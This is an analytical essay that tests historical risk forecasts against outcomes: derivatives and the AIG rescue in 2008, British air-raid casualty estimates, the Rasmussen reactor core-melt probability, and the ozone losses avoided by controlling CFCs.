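Greenspan held almost the opposite view. He said in late 2002 that derivatives had contributed to "a far more flexible, efficient and resilient financial system" than had existed 25 years earlier. In his view, they spread losses among many investors, which made trouble in one market less likely to cause a general crisis. Susan Phillips, a former member of the Federal Reserve's board, told The Seattle Times that Buffett had overstated the danger. She argued that similar market turmoil fifteen or twenty years earlier would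 have ruined many banks and brokerages, and that banks still lost money mainly through bad loans.

The industry replied at its annual meeting the following month. Risk.net's *Isda AGM* quotes Kaushik Amin of Lehman Brothers, who attributed Buffett's criticism to frustration over General Re and said Buffett was unwilling to pay a realistic price to leave the market. Jerry del Missier of Barclays Capital urged regulators not to overreact.

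Greenspan and Phillips had evidence for their view, since the financial system had just come through a stock market crash and the collapse of the energy company Enron. But neither event showed what would happen if many of the firms sharing the risk suffered the same loss at once.

### How AIG came to need a rescue

AIG's financial products division had sold credit default swaps on about $79 billion of mortgage-related securities. Most of the swaps covered *collateralised debt obligations*, or CDOs, which pool mortgage securities and pay investors in order of rank. AIG protected the top rank, called "super-senior". Lewis (2010), AIG's chief risk officer, explained in testimony that this rank had first claim on all the cash coming into the pool. Investors in the lower ranks would have to lose their money before AIG paid anything.

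The pools turned out to be much riskier than they looked. *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, 2011) points out that investors had assumed house prices in different regions would not fall together. The models behind the CDOs had relied on good loans in one place to offset bad loans in another, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the panel that Congress set up to investigate the crisis. When prices fell across the country, borrowers in many regions defaulted together.

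AIG's troubles began with falling prices, well before it had to pay for large numbers of defaults. In July 2007 Goldman Sachs, which had bought protection from AIG, demanded $1.8 billion in collateral, and other buyers followed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission recounts that by mid-August 2008 AIG had handed over $16.5 billion, and that its contracts entitled buyers to much more if rating agencies downgraded it. The agencies had already warned that they might. Buffett had described this spiral of downgrades and collateral demands five years earlier.

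AIG had made a second bet on housing, this one without derivatives. Its insurance companies lent out their bonds and received cash as security. AIG invested much of the cash in mortgage securities, although the borrowers could return the bonds and ask for their money back at short notice. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) puts the eventual loss on this programme at $21 billion or more, and compares both bets to a bank vulnerable to a run.

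On 15 September 2008 Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy and the rating agencies downgraded AIG. The company could not raise the collateral it now owed, and the next day the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion. According to Hennessey and colleagues, officials feared that if AIG defaulted, the banks that had bought its protection would have to record large losses and rush to replace that protection in a collapsing market, and that more firms might then fail. Ben Bernanke, who had succeeded Greenspan, said that no intervention during the crisis had made him angrier. He said he intervened anyway because AIG's failure "would have brought down the financial system", according to Institutional Investor's *The Fall of AIG*.

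### The cost of the rescue and of the crisis

Three very different numbers can serve as the cost, and critics and defenders of derivatives can each find one that suits them.

The largest figure for AIG alone is the total the government made available during 2008 and 2009, which Peirce puts at more than $180 billion in a study for the Mercatus Center. Much of this was loans and purchases of assets that the government could later sell, so the total is not an estimate of the final loss.

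In December 2012 the Treasury sold its last AIG shares and reported that the government had recovered its entire commitment to the rescue, plus about $23 billion. The rescue was still risky, because taxpayers would have borne the loss if AIG and the mortgage market had not recovered.

The harm from the crisis as a whole was far larger. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in January 2011 that about four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure and nearly $11 trillion in household wealth had vanished. In 2013 Congress's auditors, by then called the Government Accountability Office, said lost output could range from several trillion dollars to more than $10 trillion. These figures include the damage from the housing crash, excessive borrowing and the panic, and there is no agreed way to work out the share that derivatives caused.

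### Scoring the 1994 worst case

The auditors' worst case described the size and kind of harm and how it would happen, but gave no date. The path to a financial crisis can usefully be divided into the weak point, the event that starts the trouble and the way the trouble spreads.

| Part of the worst case | As described in 1994 | In 2008 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak point | Large, interlinked dealers, some with little oversight | Lehman failed and AIG needed rescuing | Right |
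| Route of contagion | One dealer's failure spreads to others and to several markets | Markets seized up; officials stopped a feared chain of failures at AIG | Partly right |
| Public rescue | Government steps in, perhaps at taxpayers' expense | More than $180 billion committed to AIG, later recovered | Right |
| Trigger | None named, and mortgage securities left out | Falling US house prices and mortgage defaults | Missed |
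| Scale | A "systemic crisis", with no figure | The worst financial crisis since the Great Depression | Right in kind, too vague to score further |

The forecast of the weak point was only partly right. Hennessey and colleagues count ten financial firms that failed, nearly failed or had to restructure in September 2008. Five of them (Lehman, Merrill Lynch, AIG, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley) were among the auditors' fifteen big derivatives dealers. The other five included Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that bought and guaranteed mortgages, and the mortgage lender Washington Mutual. An official who watched only the big dealers would have missed these five.

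Lehman's bankruptcy is the closest thing to a direct test of the route, because Lehman was one of the fifteen dealers and failed suddenly. Much of the panic that followed spread by a different route, one that did not require derivatives. The Reserve Primary Fund, where investors kept cash they expected to be safe, had bought Lehman's debt. Its losses frightened investors in similar funds, who withdrew their money. The funds then stopped buying the short-term debt that many ordinary companies relied on, and those companies all turned to their banks for cash at once.

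If Congress had required dealers to hold capital against their losses, AIG would have been better able to withstand a shock from housing or anything else, so the auditors' failure to foresee the trigger mattered less than it may seem. That failure still left a gap in their proposals, which covered dealers and would not have stopped lenders from making bad mortgages.

The optimists were also partly right, since Phillips's remark about bad loans fairly described where the losses started. Greenspan's belief that derivatives had spread the risk was much less accurate. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, officials during the crisis "thought risk had been diversified when, in fact, it had been concentrated."

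### The dispute over how much derivatives caused

The Commission's ten members could not agree on what had caused the crisis. They in effect produced three separate reports (R Street Institute, 2018). The six members appointed by Democrats voted for the main report. Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas signed a dissent, and Peter Wallison of the American Enterprise Institute wrote another. The score for 1994 depends partly on which report is right.

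The majority concluded that over-the-counter derivatives "contributed significantly to this crisis" in three ways. Credit default swaps made investors more willing to buy securities backed by risky mortgages, which encouraged more such lending. They also made possible *synthetic* CDOs, which hold no mortgages and are bets on how other mortgage securities will perform, so several investors could lose money on the same bad loans. Finally, AIG's obligations and the millions of contracts between large firms added to the panic, because nobody could see who owed what to whom. The majority also blamed the law of 2000 and, according to Insurance Journal (2011), believed that regulation would have prevented AIG from taking such risks.

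On this account, the 1994 worst case was roughly right but perhaps too mild, because the auditors had imagined derivatives spreading a crisis but not helping to create the bad loans behind it.

Hennessey and colleagues argue that the majority treated everything that went wrong as a cause of the crisis. They list ten essential causes, starting with a worldwide credit bubble, and reject the claim that derivatives caused the crisis. They say that repackaging a mortgage does not change the total risk in it, and that every loss on a synthetic CDO is somebody else's gain. They blame the people who lowered lending standards, gave generous ratings or bet their firms on house prices. Nearly all of the contracts that the auditors had counted were derivatives unrelated to credit, and Hennessey and colleagues think these played no meaningful part.

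Hennessey and colleagues do accept a version of the auditors' main fear. They distinguish contagion, in which one firm's failure brings down another that is owed money, from a common shock, in which many firms fail separately because they made the same mistake. They compare the first to flu and the second to food poisoning, and say that 2008 had both. They cite AIG's credit default swaps as a reason officials feared contagion. If they are right, the auditors identified a real danger in the links between firms but overlooked the common shock from housing, which harmed even firms with no links to each other.

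Wallison (2011), in *Dissenting Statement*, blames US housing policy for the financial crisis. He argues that the government's push for home ownership led to 27 million subprime and other risky loans, half of all American mortgages, and that the crisis would not have happened without them. He calls AIG an outlier and the only firm known to have failed because of its credit default swaps. He also says the Commission found no indication that Lehman's unpaid derivatives caused significant losses at any other firm. By his account, the 1994 worst case was wrong about what would cause serious harm.

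Wallison's point about Lehman is strong evidence against the idea that any large dealer's failure would ruin the others through their contracts. It is weaker evidence about AIG, because AIG had mostly sold protection. A dealer like Lehman usually bought it as well, so many of its contracts offset one another. The government also rescued AIG, so nobody observed the losses its default would have caused. Wallison attributes the crisis to American housing policy, but Britain, Ireland and Spain had housing bubbles and bank failures without that policy. He replies that housing losses in other countries were small, but this does not explain why so many of their banks needed rescuing.

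The evidence fits the middle account best. Most of the original losses came from mortgages, and derivatives made those losses larger and harder to locate. At AIG, and perhaps only there, derivatives created the kind of danger the auditors had described.

Several members of the Commission had taken sides beforehand. Born, who voted with the majority, was helping to decide whether her own warning had been correct. Wallison had published an article in October 2009, before the main hearings, whose title called the link between deregulation and the crisis an "urban myth".

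Wallison also objected to what he called a "hindsight narrative", in which the dangers look obvious and everyone who missed them looks foolish. He wrote that the Commission interviewed hundreds of financial experts, including Buffett, and that it was not clear any of them had been confident enough of a coming crisis to bet money on it. Buffett had accepted losses to get Berkshire out of General Re's derivatives business, which suggests he believed his own warning about the contracts. But that decision concerned one company's exposure, and his letter gave neither a date nor a probability for a wider crisis.

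## Checking numerical forecasts against counts: air raids and reactor accidents

Neither Buffett nor the auditors of 1994 put a number on the crisis they feared, so nobody can measure how far off they were. Two official groups did give numbers, one too high and the other too low. In 1937 a British committee assumed that sixty days of bombing might kill 600,000 people, about ten times the number of civilians that enemy action killed in the whole war. In 1975 American engineers put the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 a year, but cores have melted roughly three to five times as often.

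### Casualties per ton

To forecast air-raid casualties, British planners multiplied the tons of bombs they expected by a fixed number of casualties per ton. Richard Titmuss traced the calculation in his official history, *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), beginning with the chapter "The Expected Attack".

The Air Staff based their estimate of casualties per ton of bombs on German raids on London in 1917 and 1918. Sixteen night raids had killed 270 people and injured 818, and the staff believed that about 21 tons of bombs had fallen. That gave 52 casualties per ton, which they rounded to 50. They assumed that a third of the casualties would die. They could have used the figure of 121 casualties per ton from two daylight raids on London, or 16 from raids on the whole country during the war.

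The next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*, lists faults in the figure of 50 casualties per ton. British anti-aircraft shells caused 130 of the casualties, and a rush for a shelter caused another 28. A history of the air war put the weight of the bombs at about 24.5 tons. Correcting only these points lowers the ratio to about 38. The fixed multiplier also ignored that people tend to leave a bombed city, so later bombs fall on fewer people. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments did not know where the figure of 50 had come from.

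The expected tonnage rose from 75 tons a day in 1922 to 150 in 1934 and 644 in 1937, when the Air Staff added that Germany might try to drop 3,500 tons on the first day. The committee working out the cost of compensating civilians assumed 600,000 deaths and 1.2 million injured. At 50 casualties per ton, those totals imply 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day for 60 days. This was a worst case with no probability attached, but departments planned as if it were a forecast. The Home Office considered mass burials in lime, and in April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

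In late 1938 the Home Office's air raid department raised its multiplier to 72 casualties per ton of bombs, because 42 tons had reportedly caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona that March. About six months later it received figures for almost the whole of the Spanish war. These showed that the 730 tons dropped on Barcelona had killed an average of 3.5 people and injured 13.7 per ton. In the London region in early 1941, the rates were 3.7 killed and 12.6 injured. The department therefore had figures before Britain entered the war that closely predicted London's casualties per ton, but Titmuss could not tell from the files who saw them or how much weight officials gave them.

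### Where the error came from

The Ministry of Home Security counted 60,595 civilians killed. The registrars of deaths counted 62,464, partly because they included civilians killed at sea, as *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45* explains. Conventional bombing killed 51,509 of the people the ministry counted, according to *Civilian Casualties caused in the United Kingdom by Bombing*. Flying bombs and rockets, which did not exist in 1937, killed nearly all the rest.

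Setting the deaths beside the tonnages in *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45* shows which part of the multiplication failed:

| | Worst case of 1937 (60 days) | The year 1940 | Whole war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tons dropped | 36,000 (implied) | 34,870 | 70,995 |
| Civilians killed | 600,000 | 23,767 | 60,595 |
| Killed per ton | 16.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

In 1940 the German air force dropped almost exactly the tonnage that the committee's figures imply, but killed about a twenty-fifth as many people as those figures imply. The planners' error about tonnage was mainly in how quickly the bombs would be dropped. They thought London might receive nearly 10,000 tons in a fortnight, but piloted aircraft dropped less than that on the city in the entire war. Nobody can say what an all-out attack in September 1939 would have done, because Germany did not attempt one. But deaths per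 ton can be checked, and most of the error was in that estimate.

Part of that error came from applying a London rate to the whole country. London received about 17% of the bomb tonnage but had half the deaths. But even in big cities, a ton of high explosive dropped at night killed only four or five people, according to *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter of Titmuss's history. Total casualties in those cities were 15 to 20 per ton, while planners had assumed 50 to 72.

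Shelters and evacuation explain some of this gap, and figures in the chapter *Argument of Strain* allow a rough estimate of how much. In several south London boroughs, about half the people with a shelter close by were using it in December 1940. The Ministry of Home Security estimated that if all of them had used it, deaths and serious injuries from one common size of bomb would have halved. This implies that people in shelters ran about a third of the risk of those outside. About 40% of Londoners were sleeping in some kind of shelter that November, which on these figures would have cut casualties by about a quarter. Greater London also had roughly a fifth fewer civilians in mid-1941 than in mid-1939. Even if evacuation explains all of that fall, the rate without shelters or evacuation would have been only 26 to 35 casualties per ton.

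Protection therefore probably saved many lives, but the multiplier of 50 would have been much too high even without it. That figure already reflected some protection, since more than 100,000 Londoners a night had sheltered in the Underground during the First World War.

Errors in the number of bombs and in the harm per bomb can also cancel out. In June 1940 the scientists J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood forecast what a raid by 500 bombers would do to Coventry. A government publication later claimed that the raid of that November had exactly confirmed their figures for damage and casualties. Titmuss pointed out that only 330 bombers came, and that they dropped half the bombs Bernal and Garwood had assumed. If the totals did match, each bomb must have done about twice the harm forecast.

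Planners expected a year of bombing to destroy at least 500,000 houses and damage another one to two million. Over the whole war, enemy action destroyed 222,000 and damaged about 3.5 million more. Titmuss concluded that each ton of bombs did more harm to housing than anyone had expected. Bombs drove 35 people from their homes for every civilian they killed. The authorities had prepared for mass burial, and the number of homeless people surprised them.

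### The forecast of mass neurosis

In October 1938 eighteen mental health specialists sent the Ministry of Health a report suggesting that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Based on the government's casualty estimates, this meant three to four million cases of panic, hysteria and similar conditions in the first six months. Those estimates were exaggerated, and the ratio had almost no evidence behind it. Applied to the 295,000 casualties that the country actually suffered, the ratio would still mean nearly 900,000 psychiatric cases.

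The predicted wave of mental illness did not occur. Fewer people attended hospitals and clinics with neurotic illnesses during the raids of 1940 and 1941, and the suicide rate among women fell by about a fifth. In a sample of more than 28,000 clinic patients from 1940 to 1942, psychiatrists linked only about 3% of cases to air raids. In May 1939, a professor of psychiatry in Barcelona had told the ministry that the bombing there had caused no marked increase in acute mental illness.

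Clinic figures may miss a good deal of distress. Durodie, Jones and colleagues, in *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, agree that admissions for mental illness barely rose, but they leave open whether more people had stomach complaints and other physical symptoms of strain. They also note that civilians had little to gain from going into hospital. Croft (2016) found that wartime doctors disagreed about how common civilian neurosis was, and argues that official policy helped to create the story of an unshaken public. The true amount of suffering is therefore uncertain, but the forecast was still wrong, because it predicted enough acute cases to overwhelm the hospitals.

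### How engineers arrived at 1 in 20,000

American nuclear officials started with a worst case and added the probability later. A 1957 study, WASH-740, estimated that a reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. After polling experts, the Atomic Energy Commission put the chance at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

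A team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent three years trying to calculate the probability of a reactor core melting. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also called WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report. No large reactor of the kind the study covered had ever melted its core, so the engineers built up the probability from smaller failures that had occurred.

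The engineers began with an *event tree*, which starts from a fault such as a broken cooling pipe and branches according to whether each safety system works. If a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, the chance of a core melting by that path is 1 in 100,000 a year for each reactor. To estimate the chance that a safety system would fail, they used a *fault tree*, which works backwards from the failure to the pumps, valves and human mistakes that could cause it. They did this for thousands of paths and added up the probabilities.

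Multiplying the probabilities of failures gives the right answer only if the failures are independent or the engineers allow for the links between them. According to an NRC history, the odds were realistic only if the team had enough data and enough imagination to think of the important sequences of events, which was difficult for an accident that had never happened.

The total estimated probability of a core melt was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. With the hundred reactors that the United States expected to have by 1980, that meant one core melt every 200 years on average.

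### Expected and observed accidents

By the end of 2024, the world's power reactors had operated for 20,163 reactor-years, according to The Primer Desk. GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, counts 415 reactors now operating, so the total at the end of 2026 is about 21,000. At a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of core melts is 1.05.

Three major accidents have damaged reactor cores: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so the total is three accidents or five reactors.

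The *Poisson distribution* gives the chance of seeing any number of rare, independent events when the average is known. If the average is λ, the chance of exactly *k* events is λ^*k* × e^−λ / *k*!. With λ at 1.05, the chances of no events, one and two are about 35%, 37% and 19%. They add up to 91%, which leaves a 9% chance of three or more. Repeating the sum for other counts gives:

| Accidents counted | Expected | Observed | Chance of at least this many if the forecast was right |
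|---|---|---|---|
| All reactors, Fukushima as one | 1.05 | 3 | 9% |
| All reactors, Fukushima as three | 1.05 | 5 | 0.4% |
| Without Chernobyl, Fukushima as one | 1.05 or less | 2 | 28% or less |
| Without Chernobyl, Fukushima as three | 1.05 or less | 4 | 2% or less |
| United States only, assuming 5,000 reactor-years | 0.25 | 1 | 22% |

Three accidents count slightly against the forecast, and five seem to count strongly against it. But the five include three Fukushima reactors disabled by the same tsunami. The formula treats them as independent events, so it overstates the evidence against the forecast. Counting them as one accident is statistically fairer, but it hides the fact that a single cause can destroy several reactors at once. *The unsustainable legacy of the Nuclear Age* (2018), by a critic of the industry, counts four accidents at Fukushima and calculates one serious accident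 every seven years. If Fukushima counts as one, the interval since 1979 is about sixteen years.

The rate can't be estimated precisely from so few accidents. If Rasmussen's team had said 1 in 10,000, the expected number would be 2.1, with a 35% chance of three or more. The study's charts of deaths and damage allowed for probabilities up to five times higher than the central estimate. The same margin applied to core melts would give an upper limit of 1 in 4,000, which is slightly higher than even the rate based on a count of five (1 in 4,200). The Lewis Committee, a review panel, had said that the error bounds were "greatly understated". In 1981, five years before the Chernobyl accident, *WASH-1400*, a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, replied that experience with American, foreign and naval reactors showed that the core-melt figure could not be an underestimate.

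The choice of window can also make the study look worse, as when the count stops at the first accident. Three Mile Island melted down less than four years after publication. At the study's rate, even a hundred reactors running throughout that time would have had less than a 2% chance of an accident.

### Which reactors the forecast covered

Defenders of the study can object that it dealt only with large water-cooled reactors of the types then used in the United States. The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet graphite-core design that the team never analysed. Fukushima's reactors were of a type the study covered, but they stood on a Japanese coast exposed to tsunamis. By this reasoning, only Three Mile Island is a proper test, and one accident in roughly 5,000 American reactor-years does not contradict the forecast.

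The study's director and some of its readers applied its findings to reactors beyond those it had examined. CCNR's *All About Meltdowns*, a page by a Canadian campaign group, quotes Rasmussen's sworn testimony that Canadian reactors, which have a different design, achieved "about the same safety level as far as I can tell". The 1981 paper used foreign reactors to defend the core-melt figure, and anyone who defends the figure that way has to count foreign accidents too.

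The NRC study also warned readers not to multiply its rate by the number of reactors expected in 2000, because later reactors would probably be safer. If so, the expected number of accidents by now should be below 1.05, and the three that occurred are stronger evidence that the estimate was too low. The estimate is best judged tolerable for American plants but several times too low for nuclear power in general.

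Predictions of reactor accidents were less accurate for the largest ones. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compared predicted losses, including the Rasmussen study's curve, with a database of 99 nuclear incidents and accidents from 1952 to 2009. Events costing more than a billion dollars were about a hundred times as frequent as predicted. Losses ten times larger were still about a fifth as frequent. After Chernobyl the rate of incidents fell by about 70%, but the proportion that became very costly did not change noticeably. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) likewise found that accidents had become less frequent since the 1970s, while extreme losses remained a serious risk.

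### Deaths and displacement

According to the study, most core melts would kill nobody. The largest accident it considered, with a probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year, would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards, close to the 3,400 deaths estimated in 1957. That accident would also cause 45,000 fatal cancers over fifty years, according to CCNR's summary.

Early deaths from reactor accidents have been far below those worst cases. The core at Three Mile Island melted without releasing much radioactivity. Chernobyl killed about thirty plant workers and firefighters within months. Acute radiation sickness killed no members of the public there, and it killed nobody at Fukushima.

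Later cancers are much harder to count because they can't be told apart from the many cancers that people would have had anyway. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the affected governments, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. Estimates for the whole of Europe run into the tens of thousands, largely because researchers assume that even very small doses cause cancer in proportion to their size. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year, the NRC study had estimated about 170 fatal cancers a year for a few decades, or around 5,000 in thirty years. The Forum's projection is similar, but if the study's probability was right, there was only about a 2% chance of such an accident in all the reactor-years of operation so far.

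The study underestimated how much land people would have to leave. It projected that the largest accident might require relocation from 290 square miles. The original exclusion zone around Chernobyl, a circle 30 kilometres in radius, covered about 1,100 square miles, and the evacuated area around Fukushima exceeded 400. As with the bombing of Britain, the experts overestimated immediate deaths in their worst case and underestimated how many homes would be lost.

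At Fukushima, people also died because they lost their homes. United Nations scientists have found no harm to residents' health that they can attribute directly to radiation. Japanese authorities attribute more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the strain and disruption of the disaster, including the evacuation, which took frail patients out of hospitals and nursing homes. The 1975 study had modelled evacuation as a way to move people out of the path of the radioactivity and estimated the cost of housing them.

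## Estimating the harm that action prevented: CFCs and the year 2000 bug

Shelters lowered the death toll of the Blitz, and we can roughly estimate by how much because many Londoners did not use them. Estimating the harm prevented is harder when people act on a warning before much harm has occurred. If they succeed, very little harm follows a frightening forecast, just as after a false alarm.

A forecast is *self-defeating* when people believe it, act on it and so make it untrue. Arthur (2000), in *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?*, mocked the use of this idea to defend failed forecasts. His parable describes a German town that expected rats to invade its public buildings at the turn of the year 1000. The town hired rat preventers at great expense, no rats appeared, and the town's leaders complained about the cost. The preventers could answer that their work had kept the rats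 away, but anyone selling a useless remedy could make the same claim.

Suppose a town takes precautions against a threat that its officials think has a 50% chance of being real, and the precautions would stop a real threat 95% of the time. If no harm follows, the officials should lower their estimate only to 49%. Now suppose a similar town took no precautions, and a real threat would have spared it only one time in ten. If that town was also unharmed, the estimate should fall to about 9%.

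Independent evidence of how much harm was prevented can come from people who ignored the warning, or from calculations based on a mechanism that scientists have measured separately. Only the second was available for CFCs, because the gases spread through the whole atmosphere and cutting emissions affected the ozone layer over every country. For the year 2000 computer bug, the many countries and firms that had done little could be compared with those that had prepared.

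### Why CFCs seemed safe

Early refrigerators used ammonia, sulphur dioxide and other gases that could poison people or catch fire. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, developed CFCs as a replacement. He later demonstrated their safety by breathing in a lungful and blowing out a candle with it. CFCs hardly react with anything, and they were safe by the tests that mattered for a kitchen appliance.

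The same property caused the harm. Because nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, they last for decades and gradually rise into the stratosphere, the layer that contains most of the world's ozone. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland pointed out in *Nature* what would happen there. Strong ultraviolet light would break chlorine atoms off the CFC molecules, and each atom would start a pair of reactions:

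Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone. In the second, a free oxygen atom removes that atom from the chlorine, which can then react with more ozone. According to the National Academies, one chlorine fragment can destroy up to 10,000 ozone molecules before some other process removes it from the stratosphere. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so losing ozone would expose people on the ground to more of it. According to a rule of thumb in the Los Angeles Times (1986), a 5% fall in ozone produces a 10% rise in ultraviolet radiation at the surface.

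### The changing estimates of ozone loss

Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical account, gives Rowland and Molina's prediction as a 7 to 13% decline in ozone over a century. The research council of the US National Academy of Sciences followed in 1976 with an estimate of 7.5% for the eventual loss. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reports that by 1979 the figure had more than doubled to 16.5%, with half of the loss expected within thirty years. A British government report described such estimates as of doubtful value because so little was understood.

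The next revision lowered the estimate of ozone loss. Science News' *Ozone Depletion* (1982) was headlined "Estimates Halved". The National Research Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982) drew on drafts from an international workshop, which gave a range of 5 to 9%. By 1984 the Academy's range was down to 2 to 4%.

| Date | Calculated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
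| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% |
| 1985 (international review) | 5 to 9% |

The last row comes from *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, for which Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues asked several modelling groups to run the same cases. They attributed most of the variation in the predictions since 1974 to changes in the chemistry. Laboratories had remeasured the speed of key reactions, and modellers had added reactions they had overlooked. No revision overturned the basic theory. In the 1985 calculations, CFCs removed more than half of the ozone at a height of 40 kilometres but did much less damage lower down, where most ozone lies.

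These forecasts depended on assumptions about future emissions. The standard calculation assumed that emissions of the two main CFCs would stay constant until the atmosphere reached a balance. If emissions grew, more ozone would be lost, though rising levels of methane and carbon dioxide could offset some of the loss. In one model that combined a large increase in chlorine with increases in both gases, total ozone rose by 0.2%.

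A 1981 document from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compared three statistical analyses of ozone readings from the 1970s. All three found a slight increase in ozone, but in each the margin of error was larger than the increase. Anyone who checked the 1974 warning about CFCs in 1981 would have found no harm so far.

According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, the Academy supported Rowland and Molina's theory in its 1976 report but recommended postponing regulation. US federal agencies nevertheless proposed phasing out CFCs in aerosol sprays the following month, and a ban took effect in 1978. Resources' *Aerosol Sprays* noted at the time that most European countries and Japan were more cautious about regulation. In the mid-1980s, CFC manufacturers still held that there was time to wait for convincing measurements.

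### The hole that the models missed

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. The loss was so unexpected that they had first suspected their instruments were faulty. Satellite readings confirmed the loss and showed that the depleted area was about as large as the continental United States.

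Some models had predicted greater ozone loss towards the poles, but none had predicted anything like this. The models had omitted a critical step, although Johnston and Kaufman's panel had just expressed the hope that "omission of critical steps is now less likely". They treated the stratosphere almost entirely as a mixture of gases, where most of the chlorine ends up in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not attack ozone.

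In winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air over Antarctica, and the air becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate react on the surface of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits this gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy most of the ozone at cloud height within weeks. They do this through a cycle in which two molecules of chlorine monoxide (ClO) combine. Unlike Molina and Rowland's cycle, it does not require free oxygen atoms, which are scarce at that height.

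Susan Solomon, a member of the 1985 panel, proposed the cloud reactions in 1986 with Rowland and two other colleagues. Research aircraft flew into the hole in August and September 1987 and found the most ClO where there was the least ozone. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists published those results. The first version required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments phased the gases out.

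### The world avoided

*What would have happened to the ozone layer...?* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated an atmosphere without those controls, in which production of CFCs and similar gases grew by 3% a year indefinitely. The model included the cloud chemistry and the effects of ozone, temperature and winds on one another. Researchers call the result the "world avoided".

In the simulation, the world has lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The Antarctic hole lasts all year, and another opens over the Arctic. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds steady until about 2053, then falls to nearly zero within five years because the air there becomes cold enough for the kind of surface reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060 the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes, where most Europeans and North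 Americans live.

The figure for 2065 depends heavily on the growth rate. At 3% a year, production would grow tenfold between 1987 and 2065. That rate was plausible when governments negotiated the treaty, since Johnston and colleagues had used 0, 1.5 and 3% as reasonable cases for the two main CFCs. But 3% was the highest of the three, and demand forecasts are rarely reliable over such a long period.

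The assumption that nobody would have acted is even harder to believe. The United States restricted aerosols before anyone had measured a loss, and other governments would probably have acted once sunburn became much more common. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery* (2025) also gives some of the credit for protecting ozone to consumers and companies, who could have acted without a treaty. The simulation therefore shows the harm that all controls together prevented, which is more than the Montreal Protocol alone prevented. A more realistic alternative would be a later treaty, signed in 2005 for example. It would still have come too late to avoid much of the damage, because CFCs remain in the air for decades after people stop releasing them.

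The figure of 17% by 2020 is sturdier, because it needs only about thirty years of uncontrolled growth.

Nobody can observe the world avoided, but scientists can check whether ozone has responded to the fall in chlorine as the chemistry implies. The World Meteorological Organization's (WMO's) *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have dropped by about a third since 2000, relative to their levels before the hole. The weather changes the hole's size so much that a single year is a poor test. In 2025 the hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, and its greatest ozone deficit, 36.7 million tons (WMO 2026), was more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average. In 2026 it was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026), the US agency that tracks it with NASA, attributes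 to an unusually strong polar vortex. The 2026 hole covered 9.6 million square miles on average. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 simulation, said it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000.

The 2022 international assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica if governments kept their current policies. The executive summary of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is already out, and the full assessment is due at the end of the year. Its subjects include how spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet would affect ozone.

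### Skin cancer, plants and climate

Estimating the harm to people requires further assumptions beyond those about ozone. In 1982 the Academy calculated that each 1% fall in ozone would cause 12,000 to 30,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. Applied to the 17% loss in the simulation, this gives roughly 200,000 to 510,000 extra cases a year. This estimate assumes that the loss over the United States matches the world average, extra cancers rise in proportion to ozone loss, and people sunbathe as much as before. It also describes the rate after a lifetime's exposure, so only part of the increase would have appeared by 2020. Applying the same figure to a 67% loss would be meaningless, because nobody has studied a population exposed to that much ultraviolet light.

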